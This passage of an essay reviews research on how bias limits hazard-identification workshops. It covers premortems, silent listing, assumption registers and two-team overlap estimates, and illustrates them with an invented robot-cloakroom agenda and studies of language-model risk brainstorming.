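In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned fault tree also judged the car less likely overall to fail to start. A short list of hazards may therefore hide what is missing and make the whole system look safer, which would benefit a company seeking approval.

The experiment tested estimates, though, while a workshop collects ideas. Nobody told the participants to look for missing branches, and a team with that instruction would probably find some. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate three explanations for why people overlook missing branches. The missing causes may simply not come to mind. The branches may be ambiguous, so that someone counts a faulty starter under "battery". Or people may find the tree credible and assume it includes everything important. If the last explanation is right, a polished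 diagram from the design team is a riskier prompt than a rough sketch.

### What users of AI notice and miss

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) studied which failures come to mind when people read only a description of somebody using a machine. They recruited 960 adults in the United States through Prolific, a paid survey site. About 93% of the participants used generative AI, and more than half of those users called themselves proficient, but they were not recruited as experts. Eight specialists in responsible AI took part only to check the researchers' scenarios, so the results are evidence about users and provide little direct evidence about professionals.

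The researchers wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot, two for each of 12 recurring kinds of failure. Many of the scenarios came from reported incidents. About half of the participants read only how somebody was using the chatbot, for example to find a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and described what could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong (the recipe included a cereal containing nuts) and judged how likely that was.

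People who had to think of a failure themselves mostly thought of generative AI giving bad answers. About 28% of the responses described poor or unsatisfactory output, and 27% described invented facts. Few mentioned malicious use, or developers who collect and use data improperly, although both are common in reported incidents. Li and colleagues suggest that users notice the failures they run into themselves, and that they never see failures in how a company gathered its data. People who did not use generative AI mentioned data collection more often, and concern about it may be one reason they don't use these tools.

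The study design may partly explain this pattern. In most scenarios, participants imagined themselves as the user, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to imagine themselves as the villain. The European news study had a similar limitation because its writers had to invent a main character from their own group.

The survey also suggests that people can readily accept a failure they would not have come up with themselves. Li's participants rated failures in how people use the chatbot, such as students handing in essays it had written, as more likely than other kinds, but these were not the failures they most often thought of. The same may be true of the Bristol engineers, who accepted 22 of 24 failure patterns that somebody else had turned into scenarios.

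The setting affected the answers too. When asked generally about the impact of generative AI, people mentioned lost jobs, environmental damage and the decline of critical thinking. Once they had a scenario, they also mentioned injuries, financial harm and trouble at school. A trivia quiz and a dinner for a friend with a nut allergy illustrated the same kind of failure, but people associated the quiz with false beliefs and the dinner with bodily injury. Within each setting, people named similar harms whether or not they had read what went wrong. A workshop scoped only as "robots in a public building" may get general worries and miss specific ones.

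### The first idea and the discussion

The first person to speak in a workshop often tells a story from work, and that story can set the scale of the failures the group goes on to imagine. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, studied people on flood plains and found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. He attributed this to people's inability to imagine floods that had never occurred. If a workshop about a cloakroom system opens with a story about two guests who got each other's coats, the group may spend its most productive half hour on mix-ups and never consider a fire.

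Discussion itself reduces the number of ideas people produce. In 1987, the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe compared groups who brainstormed together with the same number of people working alone, whose ideas they pooled, counting duplicates once. The people working alone produced more ideas, as they had in earlier experiments. Diehl and Stroebe considered three possible explanations: members of a group might leave the work to others, fear criticism, or lose ideas because only one person can talk at a time.

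Having to take turns mattered most. In one experiment, people sat in separate rooms and a signal showed them when somebody else was speaking. Those who had to wait for the others to finish did about as badly as people in a real group. While people wait, they forget ideas, decide not to mention them, or rehearse one idea instead of thinking of another.

The participants were students working on general social questions, and counting separate ideas undervalues a workshop's main strength, which is combining them. In the wet-coat scenario, different people contributed a guest, a busy half hour and a missing mop, which together made a chain of events that none of them had thought of alone. Conversation is also needed to foresee the kind of disaster Barry Turner studied, in which several people each knew part of the danger. But conversation does not reliably bring the parts together. In the 1980s,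 Garold Stasser and William Titus found that groups tend to discuss what all their members already know and to neglect facts that only one member has. If only the cleaner knows that she moves the containers every night, the group is less likely to discuss it.

Structured methods have these problems too. Chemical companies use methods such as HAZOP in formal reviews called process hazard analysis. Paul Baybutt, a process-safety consultant, argues that members of a review team judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall one, stay too close to the first explanation and look for evidence that the design is sound. He reasons from the general psychology of judgment and does not measure how many hazards these biases have hidden. Still, a guide word prompts a team to consider "no flow" but does not affect whether the engineer who designed the pump thinks it credible.

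### Judging plausibility and writing it down

Experts judge whether a scenario could happen partly by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call availability. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to estimate how many people die each year from 41 causes. Participants judged accidents to be about as deadly as diseases, which kill about 15 times as many people, and murder to be about as deadly as stroke, which kills about 11 times as many. Instructing them to avoid the bias did not help.

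Newspapers may be part of the reason. In two American papers, Barbara Combs and Slovic found about three times as many articles on murders as on deaths from disease, although disease kills almost 100 times as many people. Readers' estimates of how often each cause kills people followed the coverage closely, though newspapers may also print what their readers already worry about. Engineers also hear more about some accidents than others. Nearly everyone who works on autonomous vehicles knows about the Tempe crash, so an accident that resembles it will seem plausible, while a cleaner's back injury from lifting stranded robots may seem hardly worth writing down.

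Talking about a hazard can make it seem more likely, regardless of the evidence. Slovic and colleagues give the example of genetic engineering in the 1970s. Scientists raised some remote risks of contamination, and the public first praised them for being responsible. But as speculation grew, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and leading researchers soon regretted speaking out. This account draws on a 1978 article whose writer sympathised with the scientists, so it may be one-sided. Still, a facilitator who spends forty minutes on one scenario before asking how plausible it is makes a high rating more likely.

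The wording of a question also affects the answer. Four groups of people estimated how deadly various illnesses were, each answering a different version of the question. For diabetes, the group asked how many patients survive for each one who dies gave answers that implied 52 deaths per 100,000 patients. The group told the number of deaths and asked how many patients had not died gave answers that implied 5,666, more than 100 times as many. The actual rate was 800. An engineer may likewise give different answers to "Could this happen?" and "Can we rule this out?"

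Experts tend to be too sure of their judgments. When people of many kinds give a range that they think has a 98% chance of containing the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time, rather than 2%. In a study that Slovic and colleagues cite, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range that should have had an even chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges did. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened by chance less than 1% of the time. The errors were probably not independent, because the engineers were judging the same embankment with much the same training. That makes the result less surprising but more useful as a warning, because a panel whose members share an error will appear to agree.

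A workshop's write-up can leave out any doubt that remains. A 1975 study for the American nuclear regulator estimated the probability that a reactor core would melt and gave a precise range. A review committee later wrote "we are certain that the error bands are understated" and added that it could not say by how much.

Whoever writes the record also has to file each scenario under a heading, and even specialists disagree about headings. Four of Li's eight experts reviewed each of the 24 chatbot scenarios. For three scenarios, at least two of the four disagreed with the researchers about the kind of failure shown, and the researchers recategorized two of them. Such disagreements matter more in a company than in a survey, because the heading may decide which department reads the scenario. "Guest slips on wet floor" might go to the venue's cleaning contractor, and "robot drips on its route"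 to the engineers who can change the container. If the heading fits no department, the scenario may be lost, as the question of whether patients understood their treatment was at the warfarin clinic.

### When experience helps

This account arguably makes expertise look like a defect. The years of work that narrow a mechanic's attention also teach him what goes wrong with cars, and the mechanics did better than the students on the pruned tree. Someone with no professional background would bring fewer biases to a workshop mainly by bringing less knowledge. A facilitator who excluded everyone with a professional bias would be left with people who know little about the subject.

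Asking what kind of experience somebody has had is more useful. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it deserves trust when the expert works in a fairly regular environment and has had plenty of practice with prompt feedback. A mechanic meets both conditions for flat batteries, since the car either starts or doesn't. But he sees only the cars that reach the garage. If a driver waits five minutes and the car then starts, the delay counts in the experiment, but the mechanic never learns of it.

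Experience can mislead people about rare failures. By Slovic and colleagues' figures, about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, so an engineer who worked on ten dams would have had a 97% chance of never seeing this happen. That engineer could have retired with an excellent record without knowing how close some of those dams had come to failing. Trips that end safely mislead poor drivers in the same way. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a committee of Congress blamed engineers who had been absolutely certain that they had solved the problems that arose during construction. Their confidence may have come from experience with dams that held, which would have taught them little about how a dam fails.

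In the cloakroom example, the swarm engineers see robots lose contact or stop with a dead motor every week in the laboratory, so their experience is good evidence about how often this happens, but poor evidence about fires or how long an operator stays alert. A cloakroom attendant has spent hundreds of evenings seeing what guests do when they want to go home and which ways of handling a crowd make it worse. She can judge the queue better than the engineers can, but she may still be wrong, because she has only seen guests wait for a person rather than a robot.

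## Which countermeasures reduce bias

A facilitator could open a workshop by describing these biases and asking everybody to avoid them, which takes five minutes but seems to achieve very little. The legal researchers Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should guard against a flood. Of those who judged the question before any flood, 24% thought the city needed to take precautions. Of those who knew that a flood had followed, 57% called the city negligent for not taking them. A third group also knew about the flood, but the researchers told this group to avoid hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. The online essay *Hindsight bias* reports that 56% of this group found the city negligent. Warnings also failed in the experiments on the car that would not start and on causes of death.

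Baruch Fischhoff, who worked on both of those experiments, reviewed attempts to correct such biases in 1982. Warning people or describing the bias to them did little, while long training with personal feedback did somewhat better. In a 2015 review for risk analysts, Gilberto Montibeller and Detlof von Winterfeldt concentrate on stubborn biases such as overconfidence, setting aside those that an analyst can correct with logic or by splitting a question into parts. Much of their advice on the stubborn biases is about how analysts ask questions and whom they ask.

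Training may reduce some biases. In experiments that Carey Morewedge and colleagues published in 2015, people who had played a training game still did better on tests of several biases about two months later. But the tests resembled the game's lessons, and nobody seems to have shown that people trained this way find more hazards.

Most workshops therefore do better to change what people do in the room. Five measures are worth considering for the cloakroom:

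| Measure | Distortion it targets | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Silent individual listing | Ideas lost while people wait to speak, and a first story that sets the topic | About 20 minutes, plus a slow reading-out |
| Premortem | Overconfidence, and reluctance to criticise a colleague's plan | About three hours for a complete session |
| Register of assumptions | Things that everyone takes as true | An hour to write, then somebody's time to keep watching |
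| Assigned opposition | Pressure to agree, and relief at the first remedy | One or two hours, and some hurt feelings |
| Independent parallel teams | One team's chance omissions, and the belief that its list is complete | Twice the staff time |

### Writing before talking

André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the nominal group technique around 1970. Participants are at first a group in name only, because they write down their ideas alone and in silence. Each person then reads out one idea, which the facilitator writes where everybody can see it, and they go round the table until nobody has anything new. The group discusses the ideas only after this, mainly to clarify them, and then members vote privately on which matter most.

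*Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) comes from EFCOG, an association of contractors at the US Department of Energy's sites, many of them nuclear. EFCOG's facilitators forbid talking for up to 20 minutes while people write, and move on when fewer than a fifth are writing at the same time. Each person then reads out one item per turn, because a first speaker who read out a whole list might leave the next person with nothing to add.

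The technique relies on Diehl and Stroebe's finding that people produce more ideas when they work alone and then pool them. Brian Mullen and colleagues combined these experiments with others in 1991. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, summarise the result as groups producing fewer unique ideas than individuals. This is probably the best-tested fact about how to run a workshop, although producing more ideas doesn't necessarily mean finding more real hazards.

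Silent writing before discussion also helps when one person outranks the others. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes an ethics workshop for a Google team at which a senior manager spoke first, presented the project's ethical considerations as reasons for decisions he had already made, and posted his thoughts in the shared chat during individual reflection. The junior staff hardly spoke. For the next exercise, the facilitators had everyone write an answer before anyone spoke, and they invited junior members by name to contribute. By the afternoon, the junior engineers were raising concerns that contradicted the manager. This is one anecdote, and the facilitators made several changes at once. In other sessions, calling on quiet people produced only short, reluctant answers.

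Reading the lists aloud is slow. EFCOG's teams took about 3.5 minutes per risk, including the silent period, so 30 scenarios would take an hour and three quarters. Silent listing also does nothing to correct assumptions that the participants share.

### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised a version of silent listing called the premortem. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally leave out to be polite. The team members read out their reasons in turn, and the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The procedure makes criticism part of the task, so finding a fault is no longer disloyal.

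Collins retells one of Klein's examples in *The premortem*. A team was writing algorithms to help military planners organise air campaigns. In the premortem, a member who had been silent until then said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops people used in the field. The developers knew a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. One person knew about the problem and others knew the solution, which is a small version of the situation Turner found before disasters.

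As Collins explains, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Supporters of premortems often say, based on this figure, that the method makes people 30% better at foreseeing problems, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

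Klein reported this finding as an increase in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", but the researchers did not measure whether the reasons were correct. EFCOG then described it as an increase in the ability to identify risks "by up to 30%". A team that would have written ten reasons may write thirteen, but the extra three could be the most important on the list or worthless.

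In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem by having 178 students evaluate a plan for a campus lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic, under five conditions. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After the students thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

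Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the experiment could not show whether the plan would have worked. In the 1970s, the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues showed that people who explain why an event might happen tend to think it more likely afterwards, even when they know it is hypothetical. This effect could account for part of the drop, so students might have lost some confidence even in a good plan.

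Two smaller experiments by Keysor and colleagues also measured confidence and understanding, not the number of failures found. They asked students about a university's plan to make everyone change their email password within five days of a possible security breach. Among 53 students, those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In the second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or partly in groups, and confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference.

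The most useful trial is by Dennis Gallop, Chris Willy and John Bischoff (2016). They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only exploded on contact. The scenario came from a real case, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. Expert judges scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more risks that the judges rated both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the rare, severe ones that had occurred in the real case.

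The experiment checked the lists against real failures, which the cloakroom study did not do. But its 101 participants made up only about 20 teams, all working on the same torpedo. If the brainstorming teams talked from the start, as such teams usually do, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of silent writing from that of assuming failure.

According to EFCOG's records, 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each, in about three hours per session. Of the 425 risks that reached the project registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems. The other 26% came from a later activity-by-activity review of each project. The reviewers already had the premortem's list and mostly looked for additions, so the 74% is not a fair comparison of the methods. Even so, an enthusiastic team missed at least a quarter of the risks it later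 thought worth recording. EFCOG also claims that other methods find only a fraction as many risks, but gives no data for them.

A team may list many possible failures and still change very little. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams (68 people) that were spending a year making a game. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons its project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent them. Excessive game complexity was among the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

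Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who write about premortems on government strategy, warn that the results may leak to the press and that opponents of a plan may use the exercise to weaken or delay it. They have therefore run their premortems quietly, among people who trust one another, and without a written record. A safety team needs a written record for its assurance case, but it could record every scenario without naming who suggested it.

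### A register of assumptions

Silent writing and premortems collect what participants already partly know. Assumptions are harder to collect because people don't think of them as claims. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning to deal with assumptions. Planners list what a plan assumes, identify the assumptions that could fail and cause the plan to fail, and choose a signpost for each. A signpost is an event that would show the assumption is beginning to fail.

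Here is part of an invented register for the cloakroom:

| Assumption | Sign that it is failing | Who watches |
|---|---|---|
| The floor stays dry | An attendant finds water in the storage area | Attendant |
| Every guest carries a phone with Bluetooth | Staff return more than two coats by hand in one evening | Attendant |
| One operator can watch twenty robots | Nobody answers a fault warning for 30 seconds | Duty manager |
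| Robots move aside by 30 cm, as they do in simulation | A camera over the floor records a robot moving less than 20 cm | Swarm engineer |

A useful warning sign appears before the harm, so "a guest slips" would be a poor one for the first row. Each sign also needs a named person responsible for it, or the register will go unused.

The designers are the wrong people to write the first draft of the assumption register alone. Someone can interview them, as Sbaragli and colleagues did with the modellers on i4Driving, and then show the draft to people who work at venues. The facilitator might ask each engineer to finish the sentence "This would all be pointless if…". No published trial seems to have compared teams with and without a register, so the case for it rests on how often unstated assumptions turn up in accident reports and on how little effort a register takes.

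Engineers can test some of the assumptions by computer. Innes and colleagues relate their car door lock, which relied on a moving car's wheels turning, to a 1993 accident that killed two people, in which an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. The aircraft's braking systems depended partly on signs that the wheels were turning and carrying its weight, and some of them started about nine seconds late.

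Innes and colleagues chose eight physical quantities that might make a simulated car break the assumption, such as road friction, engine speed and wheel torque. The car skidded when the coefficient of friction fell from 1.0 to 0.5 or lower. They had to link the logic to the simulator by hand, and an engineer still has to judge whether such a road is realistic.

A similar search for the cloakroom could vary the radio range, the number of robots, how far they move aside, and the share of guests whose phones are off. The engineers would look for the smallest change that puts a robot in the red zone at the fire exit. If they found one, they would have a scenario, but they would learn much less from finding nothing, because the Bristol simulator makes the red zone look emptier than it is with real robots. The search also can't find failures that the simulator doesn't model, such as a guest slipping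 on water.

### Assigned opposition

Giving some participants the job of disagreeing is another way to break up easy agreement. Yu, Hoggenmueller and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation*, tried this in a session of about two hours on autonomous vehicles, with 12 researchers at a 2025 conference. Two groups each drew cards and invented a story about a person and a vehicle, much as players do in *The UnScripted Trip*, and chose one thing that could go wrong. Each group then split into designers, who had to fix the problem, and policymakers, who had to regulate it.

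After the first proposals, the policymakers and designers attacked each other's work. The policymakers wrote rules that seemed to address the problem but spoiled the design, and the designers built things that obeyed the rules but caused new harm. Both sides then revised their proposals.

In one group's story, a street-cleaning vehicle had adopted a child. The policymakers offered subsidies to manufacturers whose vehicles had few conflicts with people. The designers responded with a button that let anyone switch off the recording of conflicts, so the vehicle would still look harmonious. The policymakers then required every vehicle to carry a government-developed conflict detector, which raised a new worry about surveillance. The other group's story was about a corrupt police officer and his patrol car. The policymakers wanted officers to pass a test before they could operate the car. The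 designers proposed a hand scanner, which would confirm who the officer was but not how he had behaved since the test.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the remedies mostly moved harm to other people, places or times. This finding is the best reason to use the method, because hazard workshops tend to stop once somebody has proposed a safeguard. For the cloakroom, one side might write down the existing rule that a trained person must monitor between 5 and 20 robots. The other side would play an event company that obeys the rule as cheaply as possible by giving the job to the attendant who is also handing out tickets.

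The evidence is thin because all 12 participants were researchers in the same field, one of the method's inventors did the main analysis, and no comparison group worked through the same stories in an ordinary discussion. One participant said the backstories had helped them argue "in a very realistic manner".

Older research also suggests that devil's advocates are less effective than their popularity implies. In a 2001 study, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a group member who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one who was playing a role. A cleaner who really thinks the robots will get in her way is therefore probably more useful than an engineer pretending to think so. Assigned opposition is still useful for attacking remedies, because people can look for loopholes in a remedy without believing it will fail.

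### Two teams and what both missed

A company can also give the same task to two teams and keep them apart until both have finished. In the hospital studies, two teams together found about 83 failures for the antibiotics, where either team alone would have found 50. The company can then use the overlap between the two lists to estimate roughly how many hazards neither team found.

Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake. For a workshop, let the first team find *n*₁ hazards, the second team *n*₂, and both teams *m* of the same ones. If the second team is equally likely to find any hazard, then the share of the first team's hazards that it found should be about the same as its share of all *N* hazards:

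$$\frac{m}{n_1} \approx \frac{n_2}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one cloakroom team lists 30 hazards and another lists 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If its 24 hazards are also 40% of the total, the total is 60. Together, the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different hazards, so neither team found about 18.

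The estimated total depends on what counts as the same hazard. It would be 72 with 10 matches and 51 with 14. For the warfarin clinic's lists of 61 and 72 risks, it is about 270 if only full matches count and about 150 if partial matches also count.

Shared training is a more serious problem because it makes the estimate too low. Two teams of engineers will both tend to find the hazards that engineers notice and to overlook the others. Suppose the cloakroom really has 100 hazards, 40 of a kind that engineers notice and 60 of a kind that they usually don't:

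| | Real number | Found by team A | Found by team B | Expected in both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that engineers notice | 40 | 25 | 18 | 11.25 |
| Hazards that engineers usually miss | 60 | 5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 24 | 11.75 |

The teams would again have lists of 30 and 24 hazards with about 12 in common, estimate a total of 60, and believe that 18 hazards remain when 58 do. Nothing in their lists would reveal the mistake. The formula gives the right answer for each row separately, but to use it that way the teams would have to know which kind each hazard is. They would also usually find no matches in the second row, where only half a match is expected, so the formula would have them divide by zero.

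If the teams have very different backgrounds, the formula can overestimate the number of hazards. For example, when a team of engineers lists 30 hazards and a team of cloakroom staff lists 24, with only 3 in common, the formula gives 240. That may be far too high, because the small overlap partly reflects how differently the two teams think. Together, though, they have found 51 hazards instead of 42. A company should therefore choose teams that will find more hazards between them, and treat the estimate from two similar teams as a minimum.

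For the antibiotic teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures in total, of which the teams missed 64, or 44%. The share was similar in the incident reports, where 9 of the 22 incidents (41%) were of a type that neither team had listed. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since seven of those nine incidents came from the same omission. Both figures are still much better guides to how much a workshop leaves out than the feeling, after a long session, that nobody can think of anything else.

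The method takes twice the staff time, and a careless company can easily spoil it. The overlap between the two teams' lists means nothing if the second team has seen the first team's list, or if one facilitator has told both teams the same story about a battery fire.

### What 70 workshops taught Google's facilitators

A good procedure can fail because of the person running it. Lange and colleagues ran more than 70 workshops for engineering teams at Google between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. The workshops aimed to encourage moral imagination, by which they mean noticing that one's own view of a decision is limited and imagining other views. Participants worked through a story about the future of their own technology, played the parts of users, regulators and people it might affect, and ended by writing commitments into their project plans. The workshops dealt with ethics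 rather than hazard analysis, but much of what went wrong in them could also go wrong in a safety workshop.

Lange and colleagues sorted the problems into 24 kinds. Senior engineers talked while junior ones deferred to them. Strong teams that got on well sometimes agreed too quickly, because disagreeing could strain relationships. Some scenarios were generic, or set so far in the future that engineers no longer recognised their own product. In the interviews, fitting the scenario to the team's project stood out as the most important factor in a workshop's success. This suggests that a cloakroom workshop would do better to open with a wet Saturday at a venue the participants know than with the Uber crash.

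Engineers also disengaged when facilitators got the technology wrong. In one session, the lead facilitator made a mistake about the architecture of a complex network, and the engineers exchanged glances and withdrew. A colleague with a stronger technical background brought them back by admitting the mistake and explaining why the ethical point still held. A sociologist who runs a swarm workshop should probably bring a roboticist from another project.

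Groups of 8 to 16 worked best, and larger groups, such as those above 20, tended to make shallower commitments. Participants sometimes accepted that a problem existed but passed it to somebody else, saying things like "that's a policy decision". Commitments kept getting attention when teams added them to their existing planning documents, while workshops that ended in a general discussion had little lasting effect.

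All of this evidence comes from the people who ran the workshops, mostly Google employees. Teams volunteered, so the most reluctant engineers never came. Lange and colleagues measured no outcomes and had no comparison group. They say they have not tested whether their remedies, such as asking for written answers before spoken ones, prevent the problems. The list is best used to show facilitators what to watch for.

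### A one-day agenda for the cloakroom swarm

The agenda below puts silent writing first because it has the most experimental support, followed by the premortem and separate teams. It also includes the register and the opposition exercise because they need few resources and address problems the other methods don't.

The company invites 12 people: four engineers, two cloakroom attendants, two cleaners, a fire officer, a duty manager, a wheelchair user and a guest without a smartphone. It pays the participants who aren't attending as part of their jobs. The facilitator, who does not work for the swarm's developers, phones each participant beforehand and asks about their worst evening at a venue. The session starts at noon because the cleaners work at night.

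| Time | What happens | Mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The facilitator describes a wet Saturday with 400 guests, and an engineer explains the robots with a rough sketch | Irrelevant scenarios, and trust in a polished diagram |
| 12:20 | Everybody hears that a guest has been badly hurt, and writes down in silence how it happened | Overconfidence, and the first speaker's story |
| 12:40 | Two mixed teams of six go to separate rooms and read out one scenario per person per turn | Dominant speakers, and one team's chance omissions |
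| 14:05 | The participants eat while two outsiders match the lists, using rules written beforehand | The belief that the list is complete |
| 14:50 | Each team sees a few failure patterns and guide words, writes for ten minutes and reads out what is new | Failures that nobody in the room has met |
| 15:35 | The whole group lists the assumptions behind its scenarios, with a sign and a named watcher for each | Assumptions that everybody shares |
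| 16:35 | Half the group proposes safeguards for five scenarios, and the other half obeys them in ways that cause harm; then they swap | Relief at the first remedy |
| 17:35 | Everybody privately judges the scenarios, and the company names a person and a date for each one it will act on | Pressure to agree, and lists that change nothing |
| 18:15 | Close | |

At EFCOG's pace, each team would produce about 30 scenarios in the hour and three quarters from 12:20. After the meal, the facilitator announces the overlap estimate as a minimum, because everyone has heard the same briefing. Scenarios from the 14:50 session go on a separate list to keep them out of the estimate and show what the prompts added.

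In the final session, people do not judge scenarios they wrote themselves, because explaining how an accident could happen makes it seem more likely. They can give a probability range or a plausibility rating, whichever the company has chosen. The record includes every scenario and the reasons for any rejections, but no names. Engineers run the simulation search later because it takes them weeks, and they use the register as their list of targets.

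The day takes 75 hours of participants' time, slightly less than the two antibiotic teams spent in total, plus the time of the facilitators and matchers. A company with only an afternoon should drop the opposition exercise first and the prompts second. It should keep the silent 20 minutes and the two rooms, even if that leaves only three people in each.

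## Whether language models widen what a workshop finds

The one-day cloakroom workshop takes 75 hours of people's time, while a language model can fill a page with cloakroom risks in under a minute. A better argument for using models in workshops is that they may supply viewpoints that nobody in the room holds, because they have learned from text by cleaners, wheelchair users, insurers and fire investigators. Sceptics reply that a model tends to produce whatever people have written most often. Participants who read its list first may stay within its topics, as the students in the fault-tree experiment stayed within the branches they could see.

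Language models could both widen and narrow what a workshop finds. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that ideas from a language model made individual writers' stories more creative but also more alike. Similarly, each workshop team that uses a model might produce a longer list of possible failures, while a company learns less from running several teams because their lists are alike.

### Simulating people who are not in the room

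In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) describe a system that tries to avoid commonplace answers. They presented it in September 2026 as a way to prepare for a workshop, not to replace one.

The system starts with five roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. A language model plays each role and names others that the product affects or that have influence over it. The new roles name more roles in turn. The program merges roles that mean nearly the same thing, and stops when no new ones appear or after a set number of rounds. For the cloakroom, the simulated operator might name the cleaning contractor, and the contractor might name the agency that supplies its night staff. (This example is invented.)

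The program then links each role to the roles it named, drops the weak links and removes loops, so that ideas travel in only one direction. Each simulated stakeholder reads the risk lists of the roles that feed directly into it, then writes its own. Zhou and colleagues got their best results from a "small-world" network, which has tight clusters of related roles and a few links between clusters.

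Finally, the program ranks the risks by who raised them. One of its measures, betweenness centrality, rewards stakeholders who connect groups that would otherwise be separate. For a stakeholder *v*, the standard formula is

$$C(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

where *σ*ₛₜ is the number of shortest routes through the network from *s* to *t*, and *σ*ₛₜ(*v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*. A risk's score is the sum of the scores of everyone who raised it.

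Suppose two engineers know each other, a cleaner and an attendant know each other, and only the duty manager knows all four. Ignoring the direction of the links, the only shortest route between either engineer and either member of the cloakroom staff runs through the manager. There are four such pairs, so the manager scores 4 and everybody else scores 0. The manager's risks therefore go to the top of the list, and a wet floor mentioned by the cleaner goes to the bottom unless the manager also mentions it. Zhou and colleagues reasonably expect people who connect groups to notice what each group misses. But the measure ranks people at the edge of the network last, and participatory workshops often try to reach those people.

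### Scoring the system's risks

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on a companion chatbot, a program that offers conversation and emotional support. They already had 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in eight workshops. Five people who assess AI ethics professionally, recruited through Prolific, rated risks for novelty, plausibility, likelihood, severity, clarity and specificity to the product. The combined score below averages every rating except novelty. All the networks in the table rank risks by betweenness.

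| Method | Novelty (out of 5) | Combined score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one request | 2.32 | 3.29 |
| Several simulated stakeholders, no designed network | 2.98 | 3.72 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles | 2.36 | 3.19 |
| Small-world network, about 30 fixed roles | 3.12 | 3.73 |
| Random network, roles added by the model | 3.22 | 3.78 |
| Small-world network, roles added by the model | 3.48 | 3.99 |

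The full system scored about 1.1 points higher on novelty than a single request and 0.5 points higher than the unnetworked group. The raters used a three-point scale, which the researchers stretched to five, so the larger gain is a little over half a point on the original scale.

Most of the gain came from adding roles. With only five roles, the small-world network's output was hardly more novel than that of a single request. Letting the model add roles raised the score by 1.12, while replacing a random network with a small-world one raised it by 0.26. As advocates of participation would expect, the choice of roles mattered more than how the system connected them.

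These gains are over other automated methods, though, not over people. The scoring also used only the 108 practitioner risks that matched something from at least one system. The other 136, more than half of the practitioners' list, matched nothing that any system produced. A risk that no practitioner had thought of could not earn credit, although finding such risks is the main reason to want the system.

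A risk with a high novelty score may not be new. The simulated parent warned that users might rely on the chatbot too heavily and neglect real relationships, and this risk got the top novelty score. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had described the harm, and the practitioners' list includes social alienation caused by overreliance on the chatbot.

### Eleven teams, two starting lists

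In the second test, Zhou and colleagues recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and formed them into 11 teams of three or four. Five randomly chosen teams received a report with risks from the practitioners' workshops, and the other six received a report with the same number of risks from the system. Every team then filled in a Futures Wheel, a diagram in which people write down the immediate consequences of a development, then the consequences of those, then a third round.

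| Average risks per team | Started from practitioners' risks | Started from the system's risks |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

Teams with the system's list found more social, economic and environmental risks (5.6 against 2.4) and slightly fewer privacy and security risks (1.0 against 1.5). They also named an average of 3.5 failures of the AI system itself, while the other teams named none. The list may have suggested these failures, since it included several of this kind, such as missing signs that a user is in danger.

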